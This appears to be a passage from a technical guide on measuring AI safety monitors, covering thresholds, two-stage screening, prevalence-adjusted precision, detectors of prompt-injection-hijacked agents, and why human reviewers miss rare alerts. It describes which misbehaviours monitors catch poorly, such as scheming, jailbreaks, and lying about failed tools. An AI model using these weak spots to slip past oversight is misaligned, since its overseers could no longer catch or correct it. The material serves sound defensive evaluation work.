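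A specialised monitor may also miss harms outside its training. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested four specialised monitors and several general models, most of them small, on the same set of about 1,400 items. The specialised monitors raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items of kinds they were not designed to cover. A specialised monitor is therefore a good choice for checking a high volume of outputs for a well-defined harm. A general model is probably better when telling harmful outputs from harmless look-alikes depends on understanding an unusual request.

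### Whether a better prompt improves separability

General models given the same instructions can apply very different thresholds. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. OLMo missed far more harmful items but was better at telling them from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 1.2 compared with about 0.4 for Llama.

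*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off among 22 models. The test contains 1,505 pairs of answers to the same task, one harmless and one showing misbehaviour, such as insecure code, agreement with a user's wrong answer or an attempt to game the evaluation. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). If the models had differed only in how well they separated harmful from harmless answers, those with fewer misses would also have had fewer false alarms. The negative correlation suggests that much of the difference between them was in their thresholds for flagging an answer.

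The researchers also tried different prompts. One asked only for a verdict. Another asked the monitor to quote evidence, name the type of misbehaviour and rate its severity. A third added a few labelled examples to the verdict-only prompt. The table gives the hit rate and false-positive rate for four models, with the d′ that follows from them:

| Model | Verdict only | With evidence | With examples |
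|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64%, 32% (d′ 0.83) | 75%, 50% (d′ 0.67) | 82%, 48% (d′ 0.97) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83%, 41% (d′ 1.18) | 87%, 53% (d′ 1.05) | 78%, 35% (d′ 1.16) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85%, 36% (d′ 1.39) | 93%, 58% (d′ 1.27) | 89%, 46% (d′ 1.33) |
| Qwen3 14B | 70%, 39% (d′ 0.80) | 80%, 36% (d′ 1.20) | 70%, 29% (d′ 1.08) |

For the first three models, asking for evidence raised the hit rate by 4 to 11 points and the false-positive rate by 12 to 22 points. Their d′ fell by 0.12 to 0.16, which could be partly chance, so the main effect was a looser threshold, even though the prompt included instructions to be conservative and report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that requiring evidence encourages monitors to over-interpret text that is easy to quote. But the evidence prompt also covered anything that could reduce safety or reliability, and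 this broader standard may have caused some of the extra alarms.

Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly reduces either a monitor's misses or its false alarms while increasing the other. Qwen3 14B is an exception, because asking it for evidence reduced both. Xu's experiment with leaked personal details is another, because adding one sentence about what to check made the monitors much more accurate. A prompt seems more likely to help a monitor distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones when it tells the monitor to check something it would otherwise skip than when it only asks for a justification.

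Replacing the model can also have either effect. In the jailbreak tests in *BELLS-O*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about as many harmful requests as Sonnet 4.5 but flagged 14.4% of harmless ones instead of 25.6%, so its d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. GPT-5.4 also raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, but it missed more harmful requests, and its d′ stayed at about 2.3.

As with batch sizes, a team should compare prompts at a false-positive rate it can accept. Even the highest d′ in the prompt table, 1.39, would give a hit rate of about 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

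### Screening in two stages

A team can run a monitor that costs little to run on all traffic, then use a more accurate one on whatever the first flags. Outputs that the first monitor doesn't flag never reach the second, so the system can't have a higher hit rate than its first stage. The first stage therefore needs a loose threshold.

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first stage is a probe that uses activations from every layer of the model as it generates its reply. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

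The second stage, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. The system then combines the two scores, expressed as logits (the natural logarithm of the odds of harm):

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe's score is 4, which means a 98% probability of harm, and the classifier's is −1, or 27%. Their weighted average is 1.75, or 85%, because the probe's strong evidence of harm outweighs the classifier's weak evidence against it. A system that required both probabilities to be above 50% would let this reply through.

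Most of the saving comes from sending little traffic to the second stage. If the classifier uses one unit of computation per exchange, running it on 5.5% of traffic uses an average of 0.055 units per exchange, an 18-fold saving. An earlier two-stage version used a separate model for the first stage, which needed about a third of the classifier's computation, and escalated about 10% of traffic. It used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, about eight times as much. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the researchers' original single classifier, partly because the newer classifier itself needs less.

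The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The single classifier flagged 0.038% and the earlier two-stage version 0.036%. Human testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the earlier two-stage version. The final system may therefore be harder to defeat, but with so few vulnerabilities, the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the probe saves computation is much stronger than the evidence that it makes the system more accurate.

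### When both stages make the same mistakes

Suppose a system has two stages and raises an alert only when both flag an output. Each stage catches 95% of harmful outputs and flags 40% of harmless look-alikes. If the stages' errors are independent, the system catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of harmful outputs and flags 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%, of look-alikes. If both stages make exactly the same errors, the system catches 95% and flags 40%, the same as one stage alone.

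Real systems usually fall in between. If the stages flag shares a and b of some group of outputs, and their verdicts within that group have a correlation of r, then

share flagged by both = ab + r√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

For a service with 100 harmful outputs and 100,000 look-alikes a day, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms from look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 16,000 |
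| 0.5 | 93 | 28,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 40,000 |

When the stages make the same errors, the system catches up to five more harmful outputs a day but raises up to 24,000 more false alarms.

Some correlation between the stages' errors is almost inevitable because some look-alikes are harder than others. Suppose half of them are easy and each stage flags 10% of these, while the other half are hard and each stage flags 70%. Each stage still flags 40% overall. Even if the stages err independently on each output, both will flag 1% of the easy look-alikes and 49% of the hard ones. That averages 25%, compared with 16% if errors were independent across all look-alikes. A third stage of the same kind would reduce the average only to 17%, instead of 6%.

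Stages also share errors when they rely on the same cues. Karne found that Qwen3Guard had learned to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. If two classifiers have both learned this, they will flag the same blunt but harmless outputs. Training both stages on the same examples makes shared errors more likely. If both read only the reply, neither can use a difference that appears only in the rest of the conversation.

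A second stage is therefore more useful if it has information the first stage lacks. It could read the conversation, examine an agent's full history or repeat a request with different data. A larger model that reads the same text can also help if it has more knowledge of a relevant subject, such as chemistry.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and two separate classifiers on the same kind of data. The probe's scores correlated less with one classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the results look better than they should. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier, so this probably made little difference.

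A team can measure how much two stages overlap by running both on the same harmless look-alikes. If each stage flags 400 of 1,000 and both flag 350 of the same ones, the second stage will remove only 50 of the first stage's 400 false alarms. Its false-positive rate on the look-alikes it receives from the first stage is 350 out of 400, or 88%, more than twice its 40% rate on all 1,000.

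## Testing a monitor when harmful cases are rare

Published tests of monitors usually contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of monitors for agents hijacked by prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included harmless cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

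To find out what such tests hide, Abbasi and colleagues ran several monitors on AgentDrift, a collection of agent sessions written by a language model. Its test set has 831 attacked sessions, 600 ordinary harmless ones and 225 look-alikes. Each monitor scored the finished record of a session:

- Two were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features to give a probability. One used ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps, and the other also counted how often the agent called each tool.
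- A small neural network read the sequence of tool calls.
- A word-based classifier read all the text in the record.
- AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, asked a language model whether each action served a goal the user had not set.

The researchers set each trained monitor's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, and did not adjust it on the test data. A team that tunes its threshold on test cases gives its monitor an advantage it won't have in use. AlignmentCheck kept its own rule, which flags a session if any step looks suspicious. The last column gives the precision each monitor would have if 2% of sessions were attacked:

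| Monitor | AUROC | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Words | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

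The monitor that used behaviour and tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of look-alikes. Its precision would therefore be three times higher if all the harmless sessions were ordinary (11.7%) than if they were all look-alikes (3.9%).

### Unfamiliar tools and new benchmarks

Agents often get new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools during testing. When every name was visible, the tool-sequence monitor had the highest AUROC of the three monitors that did not read text. When about half of the tool calls were unfamiliar, the monitors that used tool names had lost their advantage over the one that used behaviour alone. Hiding every name lowered the tool-sequence monitor's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.674 and raised its false-positive rate from 4.5% to 73.7%.

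The tool-sequence monitor had a special marker for unknown tools, but the marker never appeared in training, so the monitor never learned to use it. The researchers largely fixed this by replacing a random 20% of tool names in the training data with the marker. With every tool name hidden, the retrained monitor had an AUROC of 0.794 and a false-positive rate of at most 7%.

Thresholds can fail on new kinds of tasks even when a monitor has no untrained inputs. Another monitor used a general-purpose language encoder to convert each step's text into numbers, so it processed new tool names like any other text. When the researchers left all web tasks out of its training, its false-positive rate on them was 10.6%, compared with 0.1% in the ordinary test. When they left out banking, it caught only 34.5% of banking attacks.

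The trained monitors did even worse on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded sessions of real models. The researchers used 2,294 successful attacks and 392 harmless sessions. Every monitor trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same types of monitor reached 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others, so the attacks were detectable.

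The word-based monitor scored nearly perfectly on AgentDrift because each category of session had been generated from its own template, with distinctive wording. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions, 5% of attacked ones and none of the look-alikes. Removing digits and names barely changed the score, because many other template words also revealed the category.

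AgentDojo has a similar flaw. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of its successful attacks and 94.7% of its failed ones, but in none of its harmless sessions. A monitor that learns these phrases detects attempts to hijack the agent, whether or not the agent obeys.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both language models. This score may be slightly high because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Even so, at a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck's precision on AgentDojo would be only 9.6% with Llama. With Claude, it would be 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift, so a team can't assume that either figure will hold for its own agents.

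### Adjusting a test to a realistic prevalence

A test set can contain many harmful cases and still give the precision to expect when harm is rare. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by giving each false alarm a weight, w. If q is the prevalence in the test and p the prevalence in real traffic, then:

w = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − p) / p]

adjusted precision = hits / (hits + w × false alarms)

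In the AgentDrift test, the monitor that used behaviour and tool counts correctly flagged about 641 attacked sessions and raised 158 false alarms, a precision of 80%. The test had roughly one harmless session for each attacked one, but at a prevalence of 2% there are 49. Multiplying the false alarms by 49.4 to match that ratio gives about 7,800, so precision falls to 641/(641 + 7,800), or 7.6%.

A team could instead discard harmful cases until they made up 2% of the test, but the results would be less precise. With 825 harmless sessions, the team could keep only 17 of the 831 attacks. The margin of error on the hit rate would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 20, and the result would depend on which 17 attacks remained. When Abbasi and colleagues used this method in an earlier version of their study, one of their intervals was 2.46 times wider than with weighting. Siblini and colleagues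 compared the two methods on credit card fraud data and found that weighting gave almost exactly the same result as averaging over 1,000 random discards.

Weighting corrects only for prevalence. It assumes that the hit rate and false-positive rate will be the same in real traffic as in the test, so the harmless test cases should come from that traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this and advises reporting precision over a range of plausible prevalences, because the true prevalence is rarely known.

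If a monitor raises no false alarms in a test, its adjusted precision is 100% at any prevalence. The word-based monitor flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, its precision would be 77% at 2% prevalence, but only about 0.2% if one session in 100,000 were attacked. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, accounts for this uncertainty by calculating precision from the lower confidence limit of the hit rate and the upper limit of the false-positive rate.

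Prevalence can also change which monitor looks best. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, cites a test on real user traffic in which a narrowly focused monitor had a precision of 77.7% and the smallest Qwen3Guard model had 11.4%. On test sets where 44% to 100% of the cases are harmful, monitors that flag readily get good F1 scores because there are few harmless cases to flag wrongly.

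### AUROC or average precision

Researchers disagree about which single number best summarises a monitor's performance when harm is rare. The main alternative to AUROC is average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against hit rate. Siblini and colleagues prefer measures based on precision because AUROC gives too little weight to false alarms.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer average precision. They found 424 papers that said it was, 167 of which cited no source. Their argument starts from two formulas. Set the threshold at each harmful case's score in turn, and average over all of them:

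AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

average precision = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all cases flagged)

The only difference between average precision and AUROC that depends on the monitor is that average precision divides by the share of cases flagged. This share is small at a high threshold, so errors there count for more. Average precision therefore depends mainly on how well a monitor ranks its highest-scoring cases, while AUROC gives equal weight to improvements across the whole range.

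McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are serious, because a team will then use a low threshold, and average precision when false alarms are serious. Monitoring for rare harm fits this advice poorly because misses are very serious, but a limited review budget forces the team to use a high threshold.

Another weakness of average precision appeared in simulations with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other of 1%. Choosing models by average precision favoured the 5% group, and in one version of the simulations the models got worse at ranking cases in the other group. Similarly, a monitor for both common insults and rare weapons instructions could get a better average precision by improving only at detecting insults.

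Results from Abbasi and colleagues show how both AUROC and average precision can mislead. AlignmentCheck with Llama had a slightly higher AUROC than the behaviour monitor (0.856 vs 0.830) but a lower average precision at 2% prevalence (0.089 vs 0.152). When the researchers set both monitors to catch nearly 80% of attacks, AlignmentCheck had the higher precision (8.3% vs 5.4%). The behaviour monitor was better only at stricter thresholds. This is another reason to compare monitors at a false-positive rate the team can handle.

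### Early warning signs and unfamiliar failures

Two other benchmarks from 2026 test monitors on harder cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an agent's unethical action from the steps before it. In one example, an agent handling university admissions makes changes to the scoring criteria that each look legitimate but together favour certain candidates. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical versions of the same task, and the monitor is given only the steps before the openly unethical one.

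The paper reports miss rates and the precision that each monitor would have at a prevalence of 8%:

| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 44.5% | 82.8% |

No monitor met the paper's standard of missing at most 25% of unethical cases with at least 70% precision. The paper concludes that reasoning made monitors worse. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B's F1 on the balanced test fell from 0.73 to 0.63, but its precision at 8% nearly doubled, so a team with few reviewers might still prefer the reasoning version.

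The paper uses 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests in chatbot traffic, as a stand-in for how often models misbehave. It is 8,000 times the running example's prevalence of one in 100,000. At that lower prevalence, only about one in 16,000 of Gemma's alerts would be correct.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) tested monitors on kinds of failure missing from their training data. Nobody outside a company knows everything its monitors were trained on, so the researchers trained their own monitors on 85,164 conversations and left out seven kinds of failure. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless conversations similar to those in training.

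They also tried adding two measures of how unusual a conversation was. Perplexity measures how unexpected its words are to a language model, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far its activations are from those of harmless training conversations. The hit rates for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B were:

| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
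| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The paper reports average hit rates of 38.8% for the classifier alone and 45.7% with both measures, but these averages include the familiar failures. For the seven unfamiliar kinds, they are 31% and 39%. A team that tested the classifier only on familiar failures would expect it to catch nine in ten harmful conversations, but it would miss almost every lie about a failed tool.

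The added measures also flag unusual but harmless text. The combined monitor flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. When the classifier was combined with Mahalanobis distance alone, adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the share flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%. This fix takes little work, but it helps only with kinds of harmless text that the team has already noticed.

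### How many test cases are enough

A test with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on medical trials, sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for r, which gives the 95% upper limit:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n. The limits when a test finds no errors, or only a few, are:

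| Errors seen | Limit on false-positive rate, 30,000 harmless cases | Limit on miss rate, 60 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.016% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.026% | 12.4% |

A monitor that raises no false alarms on 30,000 harmless outputs could still raise 1,000 a day on a service that produces 10 million outputs daily. To show that the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000, a team would need to test about 300,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm.

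Sixty harmful cases are enough to show that a nearly perfect monitor rarely misses one, but most monitors miss more. If a monitor catches about 80% of harmful cases, the team needs to test it on about 250 to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. It needs that many for each kind of harm it wants to report separately.

These figures assume the cases are independent. Sixty paraphrases of one recipe provide much less evidence than sixty different recipes, because a monitor that misses one paraphrase will probably miss others. Abbasi and colleagues had 2,686 sessions from AgentDojo but only 117 distinct user tasks, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks.

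### Estimating misses in live traffic

To estimate how many harmful outputs a monitor misses in use, a team has to examine some of the outputs the monitor did not flag. EU law requires social media companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) propose a similar calculation for them in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. It divides the number of violations a company acted on by an estimate of all violations on the platform.

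A monitor's hit rate, the share of harmful outputs it catches, is hard to estimate when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of a day's 10 million outputs are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 10 are among nearly 10 million unflagged outputs, so a random audit of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of finding any. If it finds none, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the monitor missed fewer than about 3,000 harmful outputs, which means the hit rate could be as low as 3%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would have to audit about 2.6 million outputs.

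Larger samples still give erratic estimates. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) discusses this problem for rare false positives. A sample expected to contain one rare case has a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which would make the estimate at least twice the true number. Meta publishes only an upper limit for the rarest kinds of violation on its platforms.

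#### Audits weighted by score

A team can improve its chances of finding harmful cases by auditing more of the outputs that look suspicious. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system is more likely to sample posts with many views and high risk scores, but it adds a small constant to each score so that every post has some chance of selection. As in importance sampling, weighting then corrects for the uneven selection, so the estimate of prevalence is right on average even if the risk scores are poor.

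Suppose 8 of the 10 missed outputs are among the 100,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores. If reviewers audit 9,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 9.9 million, they have a 53% chance of finding at least one harmful output, compared with 1% if they audit 10,000 unflagged outputs at random. To estimate the total number missed, they should count each harmful output found in the high-scoring group as about 11 and each one found in the low-scoring group as 9,900.

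The audit is still very unlikely to find a harmful output with a low score. In this example, it has only a 0.02% chance of finding either of the two. Nearly every audit will therefore leave both out of its estimate, which will average about 8 misses instead of 10, while the rare audit that finds one will overestimate the total by thousands. It is better to use scores from a different monitor, because the deployed one gave low scores to everything it missed.

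As with estimates of prevalence, people have to confirm what a grading model flags, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false positives in an audit of 10,000 cases. A single false positive in the low-scoring group would add 9,900 to the estimate. When an estimate rises unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues send the cases that most influence it to human experts.

#### Seeded items

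A team can also place known harmful examples in the stream and count how many the monitor catches. With 250 examples, it can estimate a hit rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points, however rare real harm is. The examples pass through the same software as real outputs, so the test also reveals failures that an offline test would miss, such as a monitor that receives only part of each reply.

The result is valid only for harm that resembles the seeded items. Teams base these items on harms they already know about, often the same ones they trained the monitor on. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, a team that seeded only familiar failures would have estimated a hit rate of 91% for a monitor that caught none of the insecure code. Seeded items may also contain traces of the model that wrote them, like the template words in AgentDrift. A team should therefore draw seeded items from several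 sources, including real misses found in audits.

#### User reports

User reports cost little to collect and can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to seed as test cases. But they come only from people who notice harm and object to it. Someone who asked for instructions to make a weapon won't report receiving them. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues note that people often don't report harmful content they were looking for.

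Drug regulators have the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects from patients and doctors. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using these reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. A team should likewise use user reports to find leads to investigate and new test cases, not to estimate the miss rate.

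### A test procedure

1. Estimate the screening volume, the share of look-alikes in real traffic and a range of plausible prevalences.
2. Collect at least 30,000 ordinary harmless outputs and several thousand look-alikes from the service's own traffic. People should check any that the monitor flags, because a few may really be harmful.
3. Collect about 250 varied harmful cases for each important kind of harm, with both blunt and indirect wording. Leave some kinds out of the monitor's training to see how it handles unfamiliar harm.
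4. Train a simple word-based classifier on part of the test set and try it on the rest. If it separates harmful cases from look-alikes almost perfectly, look for accidental clues and remove them.
5. Set the threshold on separate data, then run the monitor on the test set without changing it.
6. Report the hit rate for each kind of harm, and report the false-positive rates for ordinary outputs and look-alikes separately, all with margins of error.
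7. Combine the two false-positive rates according to the share of look-alikes in real traffic, and calculate precision at each plausible prevalence.
8. Run the monitor on live traffic without letting it block anything, and compare the number of alerts with the forecast.
9. After launch, use seeded items and score-weighted audits regularly, and repeat the test whenever the service adds tools, languages or types of user.

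For the monitor in the running example, the test results might be:

| Test cases | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 ordinary harmless outputs | 6 | 0.02% | 0.01% to 0.04% |
| 5,000 look-alikes | 400 | 8% | 7.3% to 8.8% |
| 250 harmful outputs, blunt wording | 240 | 96% | 93% to 98% |
| 250 harmful outputs, indirect wording | 210 | 84% | 79% to 88% |

If half of real harmful outputs are bluntly worded and 1% of harmless ones are look-alikes, these results imply a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Those are the rates in the running example, so the precision is also the same, at 0.9%.

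## How human reviewers miss rare items

For a person who reviews a monitor's alerts, the prevalence of harm equals the precision of those alerts, which is only 0.9% in the running example. At that rate, the reviewer is likely to show the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The effect lowers the whole system's hit rate. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful outputs each day and reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of those 90, the system finds only 63.

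### How much rarity raises the miss rate

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. Each display showed overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background, somewhat like an X-ray of a suitcase. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

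In a second experiment, the researchers mixed common and rare targets. Volunteers missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. Tiredness can't easily explain this difference, because they were looking for all the targets during the same search. Miss rates therefore seem to depend on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often any target does.

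Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied much rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. They used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of luggage. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

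Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for 92% of the variation between items. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, since the data came from a game and not a controlled experiment. But if frequency is the main cause, reviewers could miss more harmful outputs in an alert queue than its overall precision suggests. In a queue with 0.9% precision and ten equally common kinds of harm, each kind would appear in fewer than one alert in 1,000.

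### Why people miss rare targets

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) uses two thresholds to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. One is the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before calling an item a target. The other is the quitting threshold, which determines how long a person searches before deciding there is no target. When targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence and gave up sooner. How well they could tell targets from other items (d′) and how long they took to find a target did not change.

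A reviewer with a strict criterion for flagging harm may read a harmful step in an agent's record and judge it acceptable, while one with a low quitting threshold may stop before reaching it. In image searches, eye tracking can distinguish these errors by showing whether people looked at the target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which targets appeared in 10% of searches. In 76% of their misses, people had never looked at the target.

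Quitting early can't fully explain why people miss rare targets. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, some people watched letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. They had no separate displays to give up on, yet rarity reduced detection about as much as it did with still displays. The researchers suggest that when targets are rare, people require a stronger resemblance to the target before they inspect an item.

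#### Whether the misses are only hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed a simpler explanation. Someone who has pressed "no target" hundreds of times may press it again out of habit, even after noticing a target. They had 20 people search for tools and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer. The miss rates were:

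| Prevalence | Without correction key | With correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets, about as many as the first group. They had evidently noticed many of the targets they failed to report. People without the key also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

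Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, note that two research groups, including their own, failed to replicate the result. Mitroff himself later reported a very large effect of rarity in the game data. Fleck and Mitroff also point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so hasty key presses are unlikely to cause many of their misses. The same is probably true of a reviewer who spends two minutes on an alert. An undo button takes little effort to add, but it probably won't solve the problem.

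As tools became rarer, people in the group without the correction key clearly shifted their criterion. They needed more evidence before reporting a tool but remained equally good at telling tools from other objects. Their false-positive rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%. Combined with the miss rates above, these rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at every prevalence and a criterion, c, that rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4.

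Some increase in c is reasonable. By the formula used earlier to set a monitor's threshold, a person with that d′ who wanted to make as few errors as possible would raise c by about 1.0 as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. These people raised it by 0.8. But minimising the number of errors means treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

### Results across 29 publications

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches at 40% to 60% prevalence and searches at 1% to 30%. To put the results on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. A negative value for the criterion means that people were stricter when targets were rare.

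| Measure | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Separability (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |

This is strong evidence that people become stricter about what they call a target when targets are rare, and there is no reliable sign that they become worse at telling targets from other items. But the size of the shift varied a lot, and Caruso and colleagues expect a new study's result to fall anywhere between −3.50 and −0.10.

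The shift was 0.97 larger in studies where people were told after every trial whether they were right. The confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the effect of this feedback could be large or close to zero. Summaries after each block of trials made no detectable difference, but all the data on them came from one publication.

The average shift is probably an overestimate. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which would happen if researchers were more likely to publish striking results. Caruso and colleagues also analysed fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, because they lacked enough data for the rest.

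Most of the studies used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, where many alert queues would be. The shift grew by about 0.54 for every 10 percentage points of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. If this trend stayed linear, a fall from 2% to 0.2%, which is less than two percentage points, would add only about 0.1. The logarithmic relationship in the game data suggests a much larger effect. Reviewers looking for very rare harmful outputs may therefore miss far more of them than the laboratory averages imply.

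Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) report in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners also missed rare targets, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But the evidence from medicine is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers of medical images detected disease.

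All 29 publications are about searching images, including displays of letters and shapes. None had people read AI outputs or decide whether a monitor's alerts were correct, so the miss rates can't be applied directly to text review.

### When people find more harm instead

Rarity can also lead people to count more borderline items as the thing they are looking for. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to judge whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change, and they found it again when people looked for threatening faces and for unethical research proposals.

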